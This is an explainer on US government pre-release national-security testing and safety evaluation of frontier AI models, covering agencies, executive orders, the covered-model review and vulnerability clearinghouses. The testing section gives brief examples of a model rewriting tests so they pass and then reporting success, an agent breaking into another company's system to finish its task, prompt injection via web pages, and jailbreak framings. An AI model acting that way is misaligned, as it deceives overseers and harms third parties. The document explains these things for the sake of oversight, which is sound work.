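# Government access to frontier AI models before release: national-security testing and safety evaluation

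## What pre-release access is and who does the testing

Pre-release access, which some documents call pre-deployment access, means that a developer lets an outside body test an AI model before releasing it to the public. The arrangements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The testers discussed here work for governments. In the United States, federal agencies ask for models and companies supply them voluntarily. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to do so.

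Security agencies use national-security testing to find out what a model would enable adversaries, criminals or their own side to do, mainly in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear matters. Civilian institutes have usually had the wider task of safety evaluation, which covers a model's dangerous abilities, the strength of its safeguards and its own behaviour. The two overlap a good deal, since both examine how well a model can hack, and much of the argument over who should do the testing starts from that overlap.

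### What a developer hands over

The simplest form of access is a login. Testers send tasks to the model through an interface and read its responses, while the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer keeps control of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy could run. The drawback is that the government loses control of its questions. An official who wants to know whether a model could fill a particular gap in a weapon design has to type something about that gap.

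Alternatively, the developer can supply a copy of the model for computers inside a secure facility, where officials test it. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued by President Biden in October, directed the Energy Department to prepare the technical and legal means of moving companies' models into such facilities quickly and safely. The department was to test the models largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning them (training them further on chosen examples) to bring out an ability. This arrangement protects the test questions but puts the developer's property at some risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a warning that federal systems full of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

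Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A near-final checkpoint is the best one to test because it is closest to what the public will get, but it may exist only shortly before launch. An earlier checkpoint gives testers more time, but later training can add abilities, so the released model may be able to do things the checkpoint could not.

What testers can learn also depends on the state of the model's safeguards. A model on general release refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters may block others. A tester who meets a refusal learns little about the model's ability, because a model that will not write an attack looks much the same from outside as one that cannot. Developers therefore "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding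 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing such a version helps measure what a determined attacker might eventually get out of the model, but it can't show whether the public version's refusals work, so a full examination needs both.

A test may last days or weeks. The 2024 memorandum gave the Energy Department up to thirty days after receiving a model to finish a first nuclear evaluation, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for up to thirty days of government access before other selected organisations get the model. Whether thirty days is long enough depends partly on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, time and computing power. Testers who have a week may spend most of it connecting the model to the software it needs. The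 Congressional Research Service lists too short a review as one way the 2026 arrangement could miss a risk.

### Three questions about the same model

A capability test measures the best performance testers can get from a model. They might put it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where attacks harm nobody, and see whether it can get from an ordinary employee's account to the server that controls the rest of the network.

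In a safeguard test, testers act as misusers to check whether the model's protections work. For example, they ask for malicious code. When the model refuses, they ask again, calling it a homework exercise or splitting the request into pieces that each look harmless. They record how much effort it takes to get an answer.

Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody has told it to do harm. For example, a model asked to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic checks might instead rewrite the checks so that they always pass, then report the program as repaired. The fault is in the model's behaviour, since nobody attacked it and its skill is not in doubt.

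American agencies have tried to define the line between safeguards and behaviour, which is less clear than it looks. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA issued joint advice on AI agents that go beyond their instructions during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any hostile party directed it. An agent that obeys a command an attacker has hidden in a web page is therefore following instructions, and the weakness is in the safeguards. If the agent breaks into another company's system because that helps it finish its assigned work, the action is uninstructed and counts as a problem of behaviour.

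National-security testing concentrates on capability, with some attention to safeguards. A typical example is the 2024 memorandum, which directs the National Security Agency to find out how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive hacking. The concern there is a person with bad intentions using a capable tool. Safety evaluation covers all three questions, at least on paper. CAISI's current remit falls between the two. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page under its latest name, commits it to focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. But the same page includes research on models that cheat in evaluations, and the centre helped write the October advice, so its staff clearly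 work on behaviour too.

### The bodies

CAISI is the US government's main point of contact with AI companies for testing, and it leads the unclassified evaluations. It has $10 million a year and, as of early November 2026, no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of CAISI's senior officials were to answer to White House officials instead of the Commerce Department.

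The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is CAISI's British counterpart and part of the government department for science and technology. It tests models for misuse and studies how they behave on their own. ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, although most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the US government's national-security systems, so it has an interest in models that can hack, both for attack and for defence. Its AI Security Center dates from 2023, according to *Tahira Nisa Mammen*, RAND's profile of the centre's founder. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the agency now wants access to "all" models (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

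The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the American nuclear arsenal. It has a role in AI testing because it knows the correct answers to questions about nuclear devices. Testers need that knowledge to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, and US law restricts who may hold it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks, power grids, hospitals and water systems. It is mainly a user of test results. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs a water plant, CISA is among those who need to know in time to get them fixed.

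Two of these names changed again in the autumn of 2026. In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order as a change of language, not technology. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By mid-October the NSA (2026) was calling its centre the Super Intelligence Security Center. Nearly all the earlier documents use the older names.

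### From the 2023 order to Mythos Preview

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to that order. Britain set up its own AI Safety Institute within days, around the time of its international summit at Bletchley Park in November.

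The American institute had no models to test before release until August 2024, when it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. No other company signed that summer, and the agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results, as the Congressional Research Service points out. In October, Biden's national-security memorandum gave the institute a formal role alongside the security agencies.

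Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institutes continued under new names. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Axios notes that the center went on testing, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to promoting the industry. It also published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

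In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it to selected organisations instead of the general public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A private company was now deciding who would get a powerful hacking tool first, and officials who had shown little interest in testing began to ask what the government knew about such models. CAISI was poorly prepared to answer. Its new director, a former Anthropic employee named Collin Burns, had reportedly lost the job that spring after four days. By 4 May, the White House was reportedly considering an order on cybersecurity and some form of clearance for new models. The next day, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

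### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Until June 2026, section 3.3 of Biden's memorandum NSM-25 was the fullest public statement of which American agency tests what. It divided the work by subject and level of secrecy.

| Subject | Who leads | Setting | What Biden asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models acting autonomously | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | Unclassified | Preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days |
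| Offensive hacking | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Classified | The means to run rapid, systematic tests, within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA | Classified and unclassified | The means to test within 120 days, and a first model evaluated within 180 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy and Homeland Security departments with the institute | Classified | A plan within 210 days and a pilot project within 270 |

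Hacking appears twice because it requires two kinds of test. Anyone can give a model a published hacking exercise, but only an agency with secret knowledge of real attacks can test a model against them. The Energy Department, not the civilian institute, led work on nuclear matters in both settings. Classified work on biological and chemical weapons was the least developed part. The officials planning it had to make sure that nobody would mistake a simulated attack for the development of a real weapon.

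Every agency that tested an AI system was to share its results with the civilian institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified material. If any agency judged that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute was to be the main channel for telling the developer. The institute was also to report to the president at least once a year. However, each agency decided for itself whether a model was fit for its own national-security use, and agencies could still test models before release for their own purchasing. Agencies and the institute still needed a company's agreement for anything involving its unreleased models.

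All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office. Trump left the memorandum in force for more than sixteen months, until 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", so the division of labour in the table is no longer presidential policy.

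The public text of NSPM-11 contains no new division to take its place. It is mainly about getting the best commercial models to soldiers and intelligence officers without delay. Trump did not address it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the text mentions neither CAISI nor NIST. It gave the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national-security use, and it directed the AI Security Center to offer willing companies joint exercises in attacking and defending their systems. These provisions cover models that the government will use and companies that it wants to protect from theft, but they do not assign anyone to evaluate models before public release. A classified annex, due by early September, may do so.

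Much of the old arrangement continues in practice, but under different authority. CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations of hacking, biological and chemical risks, now under the direction of the Commerce Secretary. Its agreements with companies also allow for tests in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies. The NSA's role in classified testing for hacking ability is now based on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before NSPM-11.

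## How the American review set up in June 2026 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In section 3, which covers testing, he gave officials sixty days, until 1 August, to create a classified method for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary arrangement for examining the most capable models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

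Three cabinet secretaries share the work. The Treasury Secretary acts directly, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Defense Secretary) through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the director of CISA. They must consult several others, including the president's science adviser, NIST (CAISI's parent body) and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the tests.

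### The benchmark and the label

A benchmark is a set of tasks used to compare models. Under section 3(a), officials create a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. The order does not specify the threshold score or describe the tasks.

Whether a model qualifies depends only on its hacking ability. Being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify it, nor would deceiving its users. The quality of its safeguards makes no difference either.

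The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other War Department officials. NIST, which houses CAISI, helps to design the process but is not among those consulted, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in the decision.

The text is unclear about who decides which models meet the threshold. The sentence about the director's "determination" comes straight after the words about setting the threshold, so it could mean only that the director sets it. DiMolfetta and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both take it to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold. The paper objects that one official would then both set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Their reading is probably right, since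 section 3 gives nobody else the job of applying the threshold.

Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company may therefore learn that its model qualifies without learning what the threshold is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may not be able to tell in advance whether a model will qualify. It adds that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies write standards.

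### Handing over a model

Under Section 3(b), a willing developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give officials access for up to thirty days and work with them to choose the trusted partners who will get the model next.

The thirty days apply to models that are already covered, but officials presumably have to test a model to find out whether it is covered. The order does not specify how they would determine this. They might get earlier access under CAISI's existing agreements or rely on the developer's own results.

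It lists the subjects on which a developer can expect protection: confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It leaves the terms to the framework. The terms on use could matter a great deal, because the NSA has its own reasons to want a model that hacks well, and a developer would want to know whether the agency may use its copy for anything besides testing. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

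Trusted partners get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A bank could use the model to look for flaws in its own software before criminals have an equally good tool. A new federal clearinghouse would coordinate the repairs. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, which suggests who the partners might be. But the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners, and Ropes & Gray point out that early access could give some companies an advantage over their competitors.

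### When the thirty days run

Under the order, developers give the government access for up to thirty days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The public gets access after all the trusted partners, on a date the developer chooses. Many accounts of the order get this timing wrong. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes early access "for 30 days prior to publication", and Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) puts the thirty days before a model's "wider release".

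Here is how the review might go for an imaginary model in 2027. The partners' six weeks are an assumption, since the order sets no length for that stage.

| Date | What happens | What governs the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer tells officials that a model in training may qualify | The developer's choice |
| 25 January | The NSA's director decides that the model is covered | The order sets no deadline |
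| 1 February | Government access begins | No more than 30 days before the planned release to partners |
| 3 March | Trusted partners receive the model | The developer's plan |
| 14 April | The public receives the model | The developer's choice |

In this example, the public gets the model on 14 April, 72 days after government access began, rather than on 3 March, as the mistaken reading would suggest. The wait could be much shorter, because thirty days is a maximum and nothing in section 3 stops a developer from releasing a model to partners and the public on the same day.

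An earlier draft allowed ninety days. Breaking Defense reports that Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the change to thirty days would let companies comply "without delaying new model releases". He is right if the government can test while the company finishes its own checks, but if officials need a finished model that the company would otherwise have shipped, the release could slip by up to a month.

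### What a company can refuse

Section 3(c) bars the use of section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that doesn't give the government access to its model before launch faces no penalty under section 3.

A developer cannot refuse to be assessed, because the text lets the NSA make a determination without anyone's consent. As Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice, the agency cannot run its benchmark on a model it has no access to. If the developer won't cooperate, the NSA may have to wait until the model is on sale, when it is too late for the label to prompt a review before release.

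The label also creates no legal duty for the developer. Ropes & Gray expect any pressure to come from industry practice. If most large developers take part, a company that stays out may look careless, and taking part, though voluntary, can become the accepted standard of care.

The promise not to require licences applies only to section 3. The government keeps its other legal powers, and in June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. Under section 5, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company that thought officials had violated the order could not sue on that basis alone.

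### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials briefed companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

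The White House decided not to publish the framework. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not, and one policy researcher promptly filed a freedom-of-information request for a copy. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who described the meetings to reporters.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the fullest account, a covered frontier model must be closed-source (the developer keeps the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. Under the order, hacking ability alone decides whether a model is covered. A model that hacks well but trails the leaders might now fall outside the review, while "national-security risks" could include more than hacking. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national-security risks", so it is hard to say how much difference the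 new wording makes.

During the thirty days, the model stays in a high-security environment and detailed logs record who uses it. Axios also reports limits on employees' access, which Nolan takes to mean access by the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict the company's internal use of its newest model, a kind of use that earlier proposals for oversight often missed. But the limits might apply to government employees instead, since the order also asks for protection against insiders.

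Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they asked companies for models as close to release as possible. That leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to resemble reviews already under way. Some companies were cooperating before the framework existed. Forlini reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and that OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6.

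Nobody outside the process knows which companies have signed up or when the first review was due to start. The trusted partners are also unnamed, and in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Axios could not establish whether a foreign government might be one of them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which gets most of its models from American companies.

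Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies which missed the briefing will stay out because they do not know what they would be joining.

### Open-weight models

Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The order does not exempt these models, but the framework excludes them and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Officials may change this exclusion. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that, according to sources, adding open-weight models was under consideration.

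The exclusion fits the administration's wider policy. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. He also argued that traditional regulations would be obsolete within 48 hours.

There is no technical reason to leave these models out. The developer has the only copy until publication, so officials could test it just as they test a closed model. The case for testing early is arguably stronger than it is for closed models, because so little can be done afterwards. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can add filters, block accounts or withdraw it. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and its owner can train away the refusals. Hospitals and utilities also get no head start in fixing their software, since attackers receive the model on the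 same day.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the exclusion makes little difference for those. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says that a voluntary review "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese companies have little reason to send an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The United States can test their models once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. It could also discourage their use through trade restrictions or a rule making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, both of which Axios reports officials have considered.

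In practice, the exclusion therefore affects developers who might have cooperated, mainly American ones such as Nvidia. The review is voluntary, so the exclusion doesn't free them from any obligation, but it keeps out some that might have wanted to take part. Nolan found companies that work with open weights unsure whether they could submit a model. Some of them fear that customers will move to closed models that seem to have government approval. Because the threshold is secret, it is impossible to say whether any American open-weight model is good enough at hacking to pass it.

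### From late August to December 2026

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency was talking to frontier companies. DiMolfetta notes that Kosiba named none of them and did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased model, so his remarks did not show that the programme was running. By early December, no designation of a covered frontier model appears to have become public. Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Hydrogen and Neon among the autumn's new models. Some of these may have gone through the review, but no public record shows whether they did.

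Officials and companies were working together on related problems. On 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA, which all have central roles under section 3, announced that they and the companies concerned had examined recent discoveries by AI developers that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that they concluded the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. But the companies had made and disclosed these discoveries themselves, so the episode does not show that the pre-release tests were under way.

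The larger change came on 4 October, when Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) names the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

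Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what part the federal government should play in overseeing it. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group's charter also covers how companies report breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

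The NSA's director still makes the determination. Section 3 does not mention Clayton's office, although he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. His influence on the review will probably come through the Force's recommendations and through Bessent, whose department shares responsibility for section 3.

Clayton's early statements were more about accidents than tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he holds developers responsible when their systems break into other people's websites, and that the task force is considering whether to make developers report such incidents. Reporting them to the government is currently one of ten voluntary steps in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A reporting requirement would inform officials after an incident, but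 would not require developers to submit models before release.

The Force is also following up on the White House accord that six large companies signed in late September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The classified benchmark does not cover how models behave. Under the accord, the companies' own staff and the auditors they hire will do these checks.

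## The case for testing by security agencies

Officials disagreed about putting the NSA at the centre of the review. In May 2026, while they were still drafting the order, the Washington Post reported a split over whether intelligence agencies or the Commerce Department should evaluate models. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) relays that report and quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying it "would be insane" to leave the NSA without the most capable hacking tools. Himes also wanted a role for Commerce, so he was not arguing for giving the NSA sole charge of the models.

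*America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) argued in April that agencies like the NSA "simply must have" a tool that greatly speeds up finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, because this is a core part of the NSA's work. Uren wanted them to have versions without the usual restrictions on hacking from every American developer, because the company with the best model this month may not have it next month. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said much the same in August when he asked for access to all the models.

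Other officials have put the case in terms of defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in July of using frontier models "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said that working closely with AI companies would extend America's lead and keep critical systems secure. Trump has since dismissed him and appointed Kirsten Davies, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

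### What an agency could learn

An agency would want to know how much a model helps an attacker. Uren describes a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who asked the company's Opus 4.6 model to find a flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing blogs and newsletters. The model found one and wrote code that recovered an administrator's login details. When James Wilson, a technology editor, made the same request, Claude found the flaw but refused to write code to extract the login details. An official who saw only Wilson's result would have underestimated the model's abilities. If the NSA had a version with reduced safeguards, it could give the model and its own hackers the same target and compare how long each took. If the model were much faster, that would be a reason to designate it as covered and to choose trusted partners quickly.

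The same tests can show which systems to repair first, if testers run the model against copies of government networks and see which ones it gets into most easily. According to DiMolfetta, the New York Times reported that the NSA was already using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. Security agencies can act on such results directly. CISA, for example, can issue binding directives to civilian agencies. In the spring, Lawfare reported, CISA was considering cutting the default deadline for fixing flaws under active attack from three weeks to as little as three days. Early tests could help it decide which systems need fixing that quickly.

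Testing unreleased American models also gives officials some idea of what foreign rivals may be able to do later. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 hacking challenges and found that it trailed the best closed models by about eight months. If that gap holds, an American model tested in January shows roughly what a Chinese model could do in September, and a thirty-day review takes up one of those eight months.

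The forecast could easily be wrong. Chinese companies may catch up faster by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, and a comparison of published models leaves out whatever a company has kept to itself. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants a dedicated government team to make such forecasts using intelligence and information from American developers. Pre-release access would supply some of the information from developers. In his June memorandum, NSPM-11, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI that threatens the United States.

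Testing might also help investigators recognise attacks made with a model. Testers who have watched it break into a practice network know which tools it tends to use, the order in which it tries things and what its code looks like. Investigators could look for the same patterns after a real break-in. The need is growing. In May, Google confirmed the first known case of criminals using AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. In June, written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said that other such attacks were probably already under way.

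It is uncertain how well this would work, because attackers can change much of a model's behaviour by changing its tools and instructions. Investigators can also study a model after release. The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*, citing the New York Times, says investigators suspect that intruders into an unclassified intelligence system used ARTEX, a tool that a Chinese engineer had released months earlier. Early access would help most in the first weeks after a launch, when nobody outside the company has seen the model in use.

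### Whether the agency should use the model itself

The agency may also want to know whether to adopt the model, since the main aim of NSPM-11 is to get frontier models to security staff quickly. In it, Trump gave the War Secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could bring in the newest models quickly from several suppliers. He also told them to set up shared exchanges of data and models. The memorandum refers to "closing the capability gap" between the public and national-security staff, which Small Wars Journal reads as a tacit admission that secrecy rules and slow purchasing had left the staff behind.

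Agencies that buy AI models need to know more than how well the models hack. Under the memorandum, the models they adopt must be reliable and controllable, and no company may be able to switch off or degrade a system that soldiers depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, subject to limited waivers. The worry, as former NSA chief responsible AI officer Vinh Nguyen explains in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, is that the security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. DiMolfetta gives an example for which the government was partly responsible: parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the company's dispute with the administration over export controls.

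The NSA has many uses for such models besides hacking. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, says that AI could help analysts triage far more of the material they collect, work that can now take days or weeks. A month of testing before release also lets the agency find out whether it wants to use the model.

### The defensive head start

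Software companies can fix a flaw only if they know about it. Security specialists call a flaw still unknown to the software's maker a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to prepare. A model that finds zero-days will find them for anyone who uses it, so defenders benefit from using it first. They can run the model on their own software, write patches for the flaws it reports, and have customers install those patches before the developer releases the model. Attackers who later search the same software with the same model should find far fewer flaws to exploit.

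Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. A lawmaker said at a House hearing that about fifty large companies had received the model so that they could find and fix flaws before adversaries did (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The trusted-partner stage in Executive Order 14409 applies the same idea to covered models generally.

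The advantage could last if serious flaws run out. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it examined. On that view, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code, and thorough searching could eventually leave attackers with none to exploit. The figure is a guess, because nobody can count undiscovered flaws, and it applies only to code that someone has searched.

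### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

If fifty companies run the same model on the same open-source software, many of them will find the same flaw, and the volunteers who maintain the software could receive fifty reports of it. In section 2(d) of the order, Trump gave the Treasury Secretary thirty days to form a clearinghouse to deal with this, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse coordinates searches so that companies do not duplicate one another's work, finds and confirms flaws, and helps get patches out in order of urgency. Companies take part voluntarily.

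The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks that the flaws are real and merges duplicates. It then uses VINCE to inform those who can fix the flaws. Carnegie Mellon University runs the platform, which CISA already uses for disclosure.

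Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). War Secretary Pete Hegseth said the government would "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities", but most of the patching is up to others. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Funding is also uncertain. The Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

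Companies also have reasons to withhold information. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that the launch announcement left unclear how companies would join and how the government would protect what they submitted.

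The order doesn't explain how Gold Eagle fits with the pre-release review. Section 3 doesn't require officials who discover a flaw while testing a model to report the flaw to the clearinghouse.

### How the head start could fail

Slow patching is the best-documented problem. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws, about 530 of which it had reported to the projects' maintainers. By 22 May, more than six weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched 75, or about one in seven of those reported, although some reports may have been recent. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

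A patch can help attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier warns on the blog page *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* (2026) that AI is good at working backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, so attackers can exploit the flaw as soon as the update appears. If a company patches its software two months before the model's release, customers who update at once are safer, but those who wait may be in more danger than before, because attackers can use other models to study the patch.

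The model could also leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* cites a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April. It also notes that each organisation added to the programme is another that could leak the model. In July, witnesses told the House Intelligence Committee that spies were targeting American AI companies and that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

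Lists of unpatched flaws are worth stealing too, and the government's security has been poor. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports recent breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Treasury's financial-crimes unit. It does not connect any of them with Gold Eagle, but Trump told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse.

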